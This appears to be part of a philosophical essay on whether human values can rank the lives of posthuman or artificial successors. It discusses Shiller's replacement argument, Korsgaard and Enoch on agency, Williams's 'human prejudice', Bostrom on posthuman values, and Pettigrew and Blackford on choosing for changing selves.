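Crisp does accept a weaker principle, that there is a reason to produce more happiness when everything else is equal. He imagines visiting two planets, one where rational beings are prepared to sacrifice value for no reason, and another where they sacrifice their own good for others and give no special weight to themselves. The rationality of the first group seems to him more open to doubt. Here Crisp is judging unfamiliar minds by a standard they may not share, which is what we need to do to rank successors. But his judgement rests on his own intuition about the two planets, and he also thinks that philosophers should suspend judgement when equally capable people disagree with them. Successors who reasoned better than humans would surely be capable enough for their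 disagreement to count.

### Is pain bad for every mind?

In *Evolution and impartiality*, Guy Kahane argues that this use of evolution is self-defeating. Natural selection explains our belief that suffering is bad as easily as it explains our favouritism towards our children. If the explanation discredits favouritism, it also discredits the belief about suffering, which utilitarians need. If we can defend that belief despite its origins, parents may be able to defend favouritism in the same way.

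Many realists think pain is an exception because anyone who feels it can tell that it is bad. Street replies with a second dilemma, about whether a person's pain gives *that person* a reason to stop it. Suppose pain is a sensation that someone could conceivably enjoy. After certain drugs or operations, some patients say that they feel the same sensation as before but no longer mind it. Street imagines a further drug that makes a man with a broken leg enjoy the sensation. He should still let the leg heal, because he needs to walk, but it is implausible that the sensation itself gives him a reason to stop it. Suppose instead that a sensation is pain only if the creature that has it feels moved to avoid or stop it. Pain is then always unwelcome, but its badness depends partly on the creature's own attitude, which is the conclusion Street wanted.

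Realists can accept that a standard of value applies only where there are minds and still keep most of what they need. Pain, for example, may require a creature that recoils from it, yet be bad for that creature whatever anyone believes about value. The standard's authority would then not come from human minds or from the mind of the judge.

Whether many psychologies share an aversion to pain is a separate question. Even if every creature that can feel is averse to its own pain, a species might see nothing bad in the pain of others. Its members would share our aversion but reject the utilitarian's standard. To show that they were mistaken, the utilitarian would have to defend the principle of benevolence, which can't be done by finding out who dislikes pain.

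If the standard holds, we can easily use it to rank successors. In the earlier comparison between humans with many friendships and successors with little suffering, the result depended on how many days of suffering a friendship was worth. A hedonist would say that number depends on how much good feeling the friendship brings, which is a question of fact, though a difficult one.

On this view nothing else counts, so a planet of brilliant successors who felt nothing would be worth no more than an empty one. De Lazari-Radek and Singer also lean tentatively towards maximising total happiness, which would mean that a vast population of successors with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller population of very happy humans.

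### Shiller's case for replacing humanity

Derek Shiller draws a startling conclusion from the idea that better lives matter whoever lives them. Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues that humans should arrange their own extinction once they can create artificial beings with much better lives. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Humans will be able to make artificial minds with any morally relevant trait that natural minds have.
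2. They will be able to leave out human defects such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody can satisfy.
3. People should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when the cost to themselves is comparatively low, even if this changes who will exist.
4. Artificial beings could use the Earth's limited resources to live much better lives than humans do.
5. So humans should let such beings take their place.

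Shiller defends line 3 by comparing it with a more widely accepted principle. Most of us think it would be wrong to enrich ourselves by warming the planet if the burden on future people would far outweigh our gain, even if those people would owe their existence to our choice. Shiller sees no good reason to accept a duty not to make the future worse while denying any similar reason to make it better.

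His proposal doesn't involve killing anyone or forcing people to stop having children. Humanity could shrink over several generations, and the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He calls replacement the "good and decent" thing to do and leaves open whether it is a duty.

Shiller also answers three objections. The first is that a good life may need obstacles. He replies that designers could include them, and that it would be an odd coincidence if humans already had exactly the right amount of misery. The second is that medicine might perfect humans instead. He expects starting afresh to be easier, and says human bodies would still need a great deal of food and space. The third is that humans may add to the world's diversity. He replies that artificial beings could be more varied than humans are, and that a few small human communities could survive for diversity's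 sake.

Shiller's argument is less independent of human psychology than his conclusion suggests. He describes the new beings as wise, loyal, deeply caring and good-humoured, and says that they could fall in love and write novels about self-doubt. Humans already admire these traits, so a reader could accept the ranking by human standards. If successors had none of them and claimed to flourish in a way that humans couldn't understand, Shiller would need a theory of well-being that covers such beings to support line 4. He doesn't give one, and although hedonism could serve, he doesn't commit to it.

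In an essay published after his death, G. A. Cohen offered a reason to resist replacement even if the ranking is correct. He thought that people have reason to keep a valuable thing that already exists, even when they could replace it with something better. *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2016) illustrates this with the case of builders who could put up an even more beautiful pyramid only by demolishing the Great Pyramid. Cohen applied his view to humans, including some of their faults, and gave another reason for keeping them, "that they are us". He admitted that a large enough gain could outweigh these reasons. Critics suspect that his attitude is just a bias towards whatever exists, and Shiller compares our attachment to humanity with bias in favour of our own race or sex.

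One can also argue for making artificial beings without ranking their lives against ours. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that creating them could make our lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after we die. People might accept this even if they think the new lives would be no better than their own, and the argument gives them no reason to disappear.

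### What agency requires

Constitutivists derive the standard for judging a thing from the kind of thing it is. Klenk and van de Poel (2023), in *Not a Good Fix*, describe this idea using the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's term "goodness-fixing kinds". Anyone who knows what a toaster is knows roughly what makes one good, whereas being a pebble sets no standard for pebbles. Christine Korsgaard thinks that one kind, *agent*, fixes the standards for the others. On this view, a successor with none of our feelings would still be an agent if it acted for reasons, so it would have to meet the same standard as us.

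Korsgaard set out her best-known argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). In outline, it runs:

1. A reflective agent can step back from a desire and ask whether it is a reason to act.
2. To answer, the agent relies on some conception of itself that it values, such as being a parent or a citizen.
3. The agent can give up any of these particular identities, but it can't act for reasons without having some identity.
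4. It needs one because it is a reflective agent, so in treating anything as a reason it also treats its own reflective agency as valuable.
5. Reasons are public, so it must value the reflective agency of others too.

Following Kant, Korsgaard calls this capacity "humanity", but the argument doesn't require a human body or human emotions. If the argument works, a successor that enslaved other agents would violate its own commitment, however little sympathy it felt. We could call it worse than humans in that respect without relying on human psychology.

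The last step, from valuing one's own power of choice to valuing everyone else's, is the most disputed. Korsgaard points out that if you call out someone's name, the person stops because you have given them a reason to. This shows that agents can share reasons, but it doesn't obviously justify the last step, since an agent may value its own power of choice precisely because that power is its own.

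Enoch raised a more general objection in a 2006 paper, *Agency, Shmagency*. Suppose that being an agent requires having a certain aim. Someone can still ask why they should be an agent rather than a *shmagent*, a being very like an agent but without that aim. Similarly, perhaps playing chess requires trying to checkmate the opponent. A person who enjoys arranging the pieces in pretty patterns can accept that they aren't playing chess, and they have done nothing wrong unless they had some reason to play.

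Luca Ferrero replied in 2009 that agency, unlike chess, is inescapable. A person who asks for a reason to be an agent is already doing what agents do, so no one can ask from outside agency. Enoch objected that being unable to leave a game doesn't give anyone a reason to care about winning it.

The shmagent is only a hypothetical in arguments among humans, but a successor might actually be one. Engineers could build something that pursued its goals very effectively and never asked whether they were worth pursuing. Ferrero's reply works against anyone who asks for reasons, but this successor wouldn't ask. Constitutivists could say that it was not an agent, but they would need another standard to say that this made it worse.

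The coherent Caligula from the argument against Blackburn, whom the philosopher Allan Gibbard introduced in a discussion of Korsgaard, is a test case for how much agency requires of those who have it. If agency alone condemns his aim of causing suffering, he must be failing as an agent, but it is hard to find the failure without assuming that other people's agency matters to him.

In a 2009 paper defending Parfit's man who doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays, Street accepts that a fully coherent Caligula would have good reason to torture people. She thinks that being an agent brings some formal requirements, such as taking the necessary means to one's ends, but that the ends come from attitudes that could have been different. The rest of us would still have excellent reasons to stop Caligula. But on her view, a successor who shared his goal would not be mistaken about what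 it had reason to do.

Constitutivists therefore face a trade-off. If they build less into agency, their standard covers more successors but supports fewer judgments about them. A standard that requires only consistency and effective action ranks a competent Caligula above a muddled saint. Caligula fails a standard that requires respect for others, but a successor can more easily fall outside its scope.

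Klenk and van de Poel argue that Thomson's version of constitutivism also has trouble explaining how values change. The Junkers G.38 was an excellent airliner in the 1930s, but passengers today would find it deafening and cramped. They argue that if the kind *airliner* sets an unchanging standard, Thomson can at best explain how new values arise, not how an old one changes. They add that, on Thomson's view, people who seem to disagree about what is good would often just be talking past each other. If successors had their own kind of agency with its own standard, a constitutivist would have the same trouble explaining how it could be an improvement on ours.

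### Williams's defence of the human point of view

Bernard Williams thought it was a mistake to look for a standard outside humanity. In his essay "The Human Prejudice", he denied that there is any cosmic point of view from which humans could be important or unimportant. Humans can still be important to one another. He argued that if we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, we send help without asking what else is true of them. Critics compare this preference for humans with racism. In a description of his lecture on the subject (*The Human Prejudice*, University of Oregon), Williams said that the critics' view itself involves an attempt "to project human attitudes onto the universe".

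Williams made the same complaint about utilitarians. According to the teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, he thought that their concern for all suffering relies on an imaginary ideal observer who cares equally about every creature's pain, and he suspected that this observer was the cosmic point of view in disguise. The notes include the objection that someone can start from the thought that suffering is bad without imagining such an observer. That seems right, since a person can pull a dog out of a fire because it is suffering, without supposing that its suffering matters from a cosmic point of view.

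Williams also imagined visitors from space who are wiser and better behaved than we are but disgusting to look at, and who propose to manage human affairs for the best. He thought humans could reasonably ask which side they were on. That question is about loyalty rather than merit. You can side with humanity while admitting that the visitors are kinder and more just, just as you can support a team while admitting that its opponents play better. Williams therefore explains why humans might refuse to make way for a better successor, but he doesn't show that no successor could be better.

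Julian Savulescu answered Williams in a 2009 chapter on enhanced beings, subtitled *What Do We Owe the Gods?* Pugh and colleagues summarise him as arguing that Williams failed to show that preferring humans differs morally from racism or sexism, and that a being's moral status depends on whether it is a *person*, not on its species. Philosophers usually take persons to be self-aware, rational beings who can think of themselves as existing over time. On this view, a successor with these capacities would matter as much as we do, however strange its feelings were.

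Pugh and colleagues illustrate the worry about prejudice with a case in which two groups of people are drowning on either side of a pier. Most of us would allow a man to save his brother rather than two strangers, but not to save one person rather than two because that person is of his own race. If humanity is more like a family than a race, Williams's defenders have to explain why. Patrone (2013), in *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’*, sides with Williams against Savulescu and tries to explain why Williams's view looks so misguided to transhumanists.

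Williams would probably have said that Savulescu's standard is as human as his own, because it is humans who value self-awareness and reason. But a standard's origin doesn't limit what it applies to. Humans invented the metre, and it can be used to measure planets. A more serious limitation of Savulescu's standard is that personhood mainly determines whose interests count. If humans and their successors are both persons, the interests of both count, but this doesn't make either better than the other.

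Williams also warned that hopes for self-improvement can come close to self-hatred. Pugh and colleagues reply that people who try to improve themselves needn't hate what they are now. Williams's warning applies more to Shiller's proposal than to most enhancements, but Shiller's stated motive is concern for future lives rather than contempt for present ones.

### Chu's cosmic purpose

Ted Chu proposes the kind of standard that Williams rejected, a cosmic purpose of creating beings that will carry evolution forward. In *Human Purpose and Transhuman Potential* (2014), Chu says we must ask what a happy humanity is *for*. By his standard, a successor is better than humans if it carries evolution further, whatever it feels and whether or not any human would value its life.

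Blackford sees no source for a duty to serve this purpose, and he also finds Chu unclear about whether the purpose already exists or humans have to choose it. Chu sometimes writes as if we could read our purpose in the history of the cosmos since the Big Bang, and at other times he presents his book as an attempt to give humanity a goal. If humans choose the goal, it reflects their psychology, and others, including any successors, can decline it. If the purpose comes from the universe, Chu needs to explain how past events can give anyone a duty to serve it.

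Chu writes of a "God-given responsibility" to advance creation, but the God he believes in is an impersonal creative process that can't give commands. Blackford doubts that such a process exists, and he suspects it is incoherent to say that it has authority over people regardless of what they want.

A robust realist could reject that last suspicion and say that complexity, intelligence and creative power are simply valuable, whoever has them. But that is a claim about value, and the history of the cosmos does nothing to support it. Stars existed before bacteria, and parasites often descend from more complex ancestors that lived independently, but neither fact establishes which is better.

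Blackford allows that Chu may only be trying to capture people's imaginations. If so, the vision needs no cosmic authority, but it has to compete with other visions. Blackford describes one in which people have ended poverty and the worst forms of discrimination, perhaps stopped ageing, and spread into space. Chu would not accept this as an ultimate goal, although most people can at least understand why someone would want it.

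## Can people judge a successor's life before they share its values?

People can easily want a future without poverty or ageing because they already value health and having enough to eat. It is harder to see why anyone should want a life whose pleasures no human can imagine. Bostrom answers that we may already value such a life without knowing it.

### Bostrom's argument from acquaintance

Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, draws on a version of Lewis's theory in which a thing is valuable for you if you would value it once you were perfectly rational, perfectly well informed and perfectly acquainted with it. Agar illustrates the idea with a music lover who doesn't yet understand or enjoy Bach's Mass in B Minor. The Mass may already be among his musical values, because he would enjoy it if he knew it properly.

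Bostrom calls a being posthuman if its health, intellect or emotional capacities greatly exceed what any present human could reach without new technology. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Something is a value for us if we would value it once we were fully acquainted with it.
2. Some experiences require posthuman capacities, so no human can be fully acquainted with them now.
3. We would value some of these experiences if we had the capacities.
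4. So some posthuman values are already ours.

If this works, people can pursue posthuman values without giving up their current ones. It would also answer Foht's question about choosing new kinds of goodness.

Bostrom gives two reasons to believe line 3, though he doesn't claim to have proved it. The first is that the people who come closest to posthuman capacities, such as very old people in good health, seem especially likely to want more of them. The second is an analogy with a tribe that has always lived in a narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge, sees plains, forests and lakes stretching to the horizon, and suggests that so large a region probably contains great riches. Posthumans could likewise live in far more ways than humans can, and it would be odd if the smaller range open to humans already included all the best ones.

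But a larger range of possible lives probably includes more bad ones too. Bostrom accepts that some posthuman lives would be wretched, and claims only that some would be very good. That claim is hard to deny, but someone choosing a treatment needs to know which kind of life it leads to.

Line 3 also has a problem that no survey of healthy old people could fix. Bostrom opens his essay with George Berkeley's remark that if we knew what it was to be an angel for one hour, we would return to this world with loathing, even if we could sit on its brightest throne. The hour might have taught the person who returned what they had been missing, or it might have changed their tastes, so having tried both lives doesn't necessarily make them a good judge.

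Suppose one treatment lets a woman hear new patterns in sound without changing her tastes, and another makes her love any sound above a certain pitch. After either treatment she values the new music, but only the first reveals something about what she was already disposed to value. If the second counted as acquaintance, a drug that made everyone enjoy cruelty would show that cruelty had been among our values all along. Bostrom therefore needs to distinguish acquainting people with a thing from altering them until they like it. This is fairly easy for hearing but much harder for a successor whose emotions differ from ours throughout, because people may be unable to get acquainted with its life without acquiring the emotions that make it enjoyable.

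Agar objects to the theory by imagining posthumans who have a keen sense of smell and enjoy the scent of dog excrement. If we would enjoy it too with their sense of smell, the theory implies that it is one of our values now. I don't think this objection is very damaging, since many people find blue cheese disgusting until they learn to like it, and a harmless pleasure may be a very small value. Agar's more serious objection is that full acquaintance could remove values as well as add them. A person who had heard posthuman music might lose all interest in Mozart. Bostrom replies that human listeners who learn to appreciate Schoenberg can still delight in folk songs. This is true, but it is only weak evidence about posthuman listeners.

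### Vaccari on unknown reasons

Andrés Vaccari, in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?* (2019), objects that "an unknown by definition cannot be a reason". He accepts that people can have reasons to do something they have never tried. Someone who has never been kite-surfing, for example, may know that it is safe and that they like flying. But Vaccari thinks nobody has comparable reasons for bringing about posthumanity, because it would be the combined result of countless choices by people with different values, some of whom wouldn't want what they chose. If fifty people in a group of a hundred enhance themselves and win more of the available jobs, the other fifty may have to do the same to keep up.

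Vaccari's principle holds for complete ignorance. If you know nothing about a parcel's contents, they give you no reason to open it. But people often act sensibly on partial knowledge. A chemist can have a good reason to run an experiment without knowing how it will turn out. Jonathan Glover suggested in 1984 that human intelligence might reach a limit in understanding the universe, and that our descendants might be thankful if we had raised that limit. Anyone who wants the universe understood has some reason to raise it, even without knowing what people would then discover.

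As Vaccari points out, the principle also counts against his natural allies, the critics who reject enhancement because they predict it will lead to an appalling posthuman future. Their prediction is no better than the transhumanists'.

Vaccari then looks for a theory of value that could show that posthumanity would be beneficial. He finds four in Bostrom's writings and rejects all of them.

On the first view, we measure benefit by comparing possible lives from the point of view of the person who lives them. Bostrom compares someone who dies of a painful illness at 15, after a life of poverty and isolation, with someone who has 80 years of love, friendship and worthwhile achievement. Vaccari accepts that parents might use such comparisons to choose between possible children. He doubts that the comparisons can guide a project lasting many generations, because nobody knows which lives later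 generations will be choosing between.

On the second theory, capacities such as memory and intelligence are good in themselves. Vaccari replies that even if memory is good in itself, more memory need not be better. A capacity also doesn't guarantee a good life. He borrows the example of Cynthia, who has great empathy and could have been a kind social worker, but uses her gift to sell nonexistent properties to pensioners. Bostrom answers that a capacity is valuable in the way money is. Money normally makes a life better, although it sometimes gets people robbed and murdered. "Normally" is hard to apply to circumstances nobody has seen, so Bostrom assumes a society that suits posthumans about as well as ours suits us. This assumption makes his claim easier to defend but less informative about the futures people are likely to get.

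The third theory bases value on what most people want. Vaccari objects that a whole society could cherish mass suicide, and that transhumanist values are less widely shared than Bostrom implies. Bostrom once described how "we" live, with supermarkets, telephones, cars and hospital births, but Vaccari thinks this description fits only a small proportion of humanity.

The fourth combines the argument from acquaintance with a picture of overlapping regions, in which posthumans can have a wider range of experiences than humans, just as humans can have experiences that mice can't. Vaccari replies that we could just as well picture many separate worlds, none wider or better than another. The picture of overlapping regions also treats every new point in the region as equally worth reaching. Gills, wings and eyes that see the whole electromagnetic spectrum would all extend our access, and we can't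 use the picture to choose among them.

Nearly all of these objections are about knowledge. They show that nobody can predict what posthumans will be like, whether greater capacities will make them happy, or how many people want to join them. Vaccari calls posthumanity an unintelligible concept, but something can be unpredictable without being unintelligible. Only his picture of separate worlds gives a reason to doubt that "better" makes sense here. He argues that we can call one life better than another only if we can measure both in the same terms, at least to some degree. If human and posthuman lives had nothing in common, the comparison would be meaningless. Vaccari shows that Bostrom has not ruled this out, but not that it is true.

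### Lions, wildebeest and 135 Earths

Søren Holm argued in 2016 that we can rank one lion above another but can't rank a thriving lion against a thriving wildebeest. A lion does well by hunting and a wildebeest by grazing and avoiding lions, so each does badly by the other's standard. If successors differ from us as wildebeest differ from lions, then a thriving successor ranks neither above nor below a thriving human.

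Bostrom discusses a similar objection about plants, which holds that it would not be good for a clover to turn into a rhododendron, and that a flourishing rhododendron is no better off than a flourishing clover. He replies that a clover doesn't want to be a rhododendron, and "needs" water only in the sense that a clock needs winding. People's interests, however, depend partly on what they care about, and they can want a longer life or a better mind.

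This explains how becoming posthuman could be good *for a particular woman*, given what she wants, but it doesn't rank her life against that of a successor who was never human and never wanted those things. Holm's lions and wildebeest are still hard to rank, even though both have interests.

Some lions' lives can still be compared with some wildebeest's lives. If a lion starves slowly with a broken jaw and a wildebeest lives to old age in good health, most people would say that the wildebeest has the better life, and they don't need a theory of what lions and wildebeest have in common to say it. Bostrom says more generally that some pairs of lives may be impossible to compare, but that his argument needs only some pairs in which one life is definitely better.

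The earlier scores for suffering and friendship show why both can be true. If a friendship is worth *w* days of suffering, the human scored 6*w* − 30 and the successor, with its one lasting friendship, scored *w* − 2. If the successor had seven such friendships instead, it would score 7*w* − 2, which is *w* + 28 more than the human. It would therefore score higher whatever *w* is, as long as friendship isn't bad. We need an exchange rate only when each life is better than the other in some respect.

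Two people who disagree about *w* can therefore agree about this pair. But both measures come from a human list of goods. If the successors' own list included a third good, which humans have and successors lack, the successors might not accept that their lives were better. A comparison is safest when one life does at least as well on everything either side values. The more a successor's concerns differ from ours, the fewer such comparisons there will be.

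Holm's other example shows that it can be hard to compare amounts even when the lives are exactly alike. By simple addition, 135 copies of the Earth are worth 135 times as much as one. If value instead grows with the square root of the number of copies, they are worth about 11.6 times as much. People who use either rule will agree that 135 Earths are better than one, assuming that one Earth is good. But they will disagree about whether the copies are better than a single planet of successors worth 20 present Earths, because the copies are worth more than that by addition and less by the square root. No further facts about life on these planets would settle which rule is right. This is a difficulty for Shiller and anyone else who wants to weigh numbers of lives against their quality, but it doesn't affect the simpler rankings.

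### Paul, Pettigrew and the values of future selves

Even someone who could rank the lives would have to decide whose values to use. L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches you something you can't learn any other way and also changes the standards by which you judge it. In a passage that Blackford quotes, Paul asks which preferences should matter most when you decide whether to have such an experience: "Your preferences now, or your preferences after the experience?"

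A person's preferences after an experience can favor the worse choice, even though she is the one who has to live with the result. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) describes an imaginary woman, Deborah, who wants a baby and has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about the age of forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. But if she does conceive now, she will most likely love that child so much that she would not swap it for the healthy one she might have had. She would be glad of her choice, even though it would have been better to wait.

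Paul and Cass Sunstein raise the same worry about nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them. One proposed test of a nudge is whether people judge it legitimate afterwards. As Pettigrew describes their objection, people may approve only because the nudge changed their values. A treatment that made everyone who took it delighted with the company selling it would easily pass such a test.

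Pettigrew proposes that a person facing such a choice should think of himself as a collective of selves with different values, and weigh their values against one another. One of his examples is Aneri, who must choose between becoming a conservation officer and joining the police. She now prefers the conservation job because it leaves her slightly more freedom. If she joins the police, she will probably come to value conformity more, and the job will then suit her very well.

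We can put numbers on a simplified version of her choice. Suppose that the conservation job scores 8 by her present values, which it will not change. The police job scores 3 by her present values and 9 by the values it will give her. If her present self has weight *p* and her future self has the rest, the police job scores

3*p* + 9(1 − *p*) = 9 − 6*p*.

With equal weights, that comes to 6, so she should choose conservation. She should choose the police job only if her present self has less than a sixth of the total weight.

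The same sum would apply to a woman considering a treatment that would change her psychology, but the numbers would be much less reliable. Both selves' scores have to be on one scale, and Pettigrew devotes a chapter to whether this is possible. Suppose the treated woman would feel everything ten times as intensely, and someone proposes counting her 9 as 90. Even if the present self has nine tenths of the weight, this raises the treatment's score from 3.6 to 11.7, which is higher than the score for staying the same. A successor with a very long life might also contain hundreds of future selves who together outweigh the present one. Weighting is a reasonable way for a person to be fair to her future selves, but a high total doesn't show that their values are better than her present ones.

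### Blackford on present values

Blackford thinks we probably have to choose by our present values, but those values usually allow for some change in themselves. Children generally want to grow up, even if they sense that adults care about other things. One of Pettigrew's characters, Giang, values seriousness in everything and can't see the point of frivolity, yet he would like to value frivolity a little more. His present values therefore support a decision to spend time with a wittier friend, knowing that he will pick up some of her tastes.

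A person who chooses by her present values can also care whether her later selves are satisfied, so in many cases Blackford and Pettigrew will give the same advice. They differ over someone who doesn't care, because her future values may still deserve some weight on Pettigrew's approach, but it is hard to see why they would on Blackford's.

Blackford borrows a distinction from the philosopher Agnes Callard to show how radical enhancement differs from ordinary changes. People who *aspire* to be doctors or parents have some idea, though an imperfect one, of the values they will acquire, because they have watched other doctors and parents. An American who sets off for Europe to "find herself" is having an *adventure*, with no definite idea of what she will become. Blackford thinks radical enhancement is a risky adventure, "doubly unknown" because it would transform people in a way that nobody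 has yet observed. The man with the brain stimulator had lived in both of the states he was choosing between, but the first person to choose radical enhancement would have lived in only one and could not ask anyone who had lived in both.

The difficulty should therefore shrink over time. Once some people had lived with a new psychology, others could watch them and decide whether they wanted to be like them. The observers would learn how the changed people behaved and whether they seemed happy, but they would still have to decide whether that kind of happiness was worth having.

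Present values are also less definite than the word "values" suggests. In a survey cited by Bostrom, only 27% of people said they would like to live to 100 or beyond. When asked whether reaching that age would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and a life without smoking, alcohol or stress, 64% said yes. An adviser who wanted to respect these people's values would have to decide which answer to believe.

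Blackford adds that if our ancestors had foreseen many of the changes we now welcome, such as the decline of sexual taboos and of some old reasons for going to war, they might have prevented them. Bostrom makes a similar argument by comparing becoming posthuman to growing up. He argues that adults differ enormously from infants, yet nobody thinks it bad for a child to grow up, and that if humans normally matured into posthumans, we would see failing to do so as a misfortune.

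Both arguments rely on approval after the event, which Deborah's case gave us reason to distrust. If people normally became cruel at thirty, cruel adults would pity anyone who stayed kind. The historical examples are better because we can defend some of them to our ancestors by their own standards. Our ancestors also wanted their sons to come home alive, so they had a reason to give up bad arguments for war even while they still believed them.

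### Fifty small steps

Because the first radical enhancements would be so uncertain, Blackford wants people to take stock after each moderate step, so that they can stop if the results are bad by the values they hold at the time. This is good advice for catching accidents. If a treatment for anxiety makes people reckless, it is much better to discover this while the effect is mild.

Small steps do less to protect the values themselves. Suppose each step preserves 95% of the values people held just before it. After ten steps, about 60% of the original values remain (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), and after fifty, only about 8% (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08). Smaller steps only delay the loss. If each step preserves 99%, about 8% remain after 250 steps.

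The calculation depends on the assumptions that values can be counted and that every value is equally likely to be lost at each step, which might be false. If people protected 40% of their values from any loss, about 45% of the total would survive fifty steps. The calculation also ignores new values, and a person who loses a taste for revenge and gains a love of music hasn't obviously been harmed. But it does show that almost nothing can change between one stocktake and the next while a lot changes over the whole series.

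Bostrom lists conditions under which someone would most plausibly remain the same person while becoming posthuman. They include that the changes are gradual, that she chooses each step freely and competently, and that she keeps her memories and many of her basic desires. The condition about desires is ambiguous when there are many steps. If she has to keep many of the desires she had just before each step, she can meet it fifty times and end with almost none of those she started with. If she has to keep many of her original desires, the condition prevents this, but at some point she will have to stop changing to keep meeting it.

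In the blog post *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), Scott Alexander imagines someone offering Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that will make him 1% less reluctant to murder. Gandhi would never take a pill that turned him into a murderer, but with 99% of his reluctance he would still be extremely peaceful, and he could give the money to charity. On reflection, he might be willing to take five pills. But the decision about the sixth belongs to a man with only 95% of Gandhi's reluctance, who cares a little less about pacifism and would be comfortable at 90%. At 90%, he would be comfortable at 85%, and eventually he goes on a murderous rampage.

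Alexander's remedy is a fence, meaning a limit set in advance. Before he starts, Gandhi could swear to take only five pills, or give his most valued possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth. The limit of five is fairly arbitrary, but a definite limit is easier to defend than a vague intention to stop in time. This suggests that each stocktake on Blackford's route should compare people with those at the start of the series, not just with those at the previous step.

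But a fence protects a person's current values whether they are good or bad. Like Gandhi, a murderer offered a million dollars for each pill that makes him 1% *more* reluctant to kill would accept a few pills and be horrified by where they led. He too could ask a friend to help him stop at five, but most of us would hope the friend failed. So Gandhi's story alarms us because we share his view of murder, not because of the slide alone.

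Limits also bind people who will disagree with them. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Fernando, can irrevocably commit a tenth of his pension to charity, although he knows that once he retires he will want his children to have the money. A generation that fixed a limit for all its descendants would be in a similar position, except that it would be binding other people rather than itself.

When one judge, with the same values throughout, prefers each stage to the one before, approving of each step amounts to approving of the result. Someone who prefers tea to water and coffee to tea should prefer coffee to water. In Gandhi's case the judge keeps changing. The original Gandhi approves of the man at 95%, who approves of the man at 90%, but the original doesn't approve of the man at 90%.

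He could still approve in advance of whatever his later selves decide, much as parents leave some decisions to their grown-up children. That would make sense if each step left him better informed or more patient, because he would then have reason to trust his later selves' decisions more than his own. But these pills weaken the concern he would be trusting his later selves to act on, so approving in advance would be foolish.

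For a long series of changes, we could ask whether people at the end could justify every step to people at the beginning, using evidence the first people could check and reasons they already accepted. Suppose a hundred small changes produced the successors who object to favouring one's own children. If the changes gave parents a more vivid idea of how strangers' children live, the first generation might follow the whole explanation and come to agree. If some of the changes worked by dulling parents' love, the justification would fail at those steps, even if everyone alive at the time had approved of them. The test is cautious, because a successor whose values really were better would also fail it if nothing we now care about could lead us to those values.
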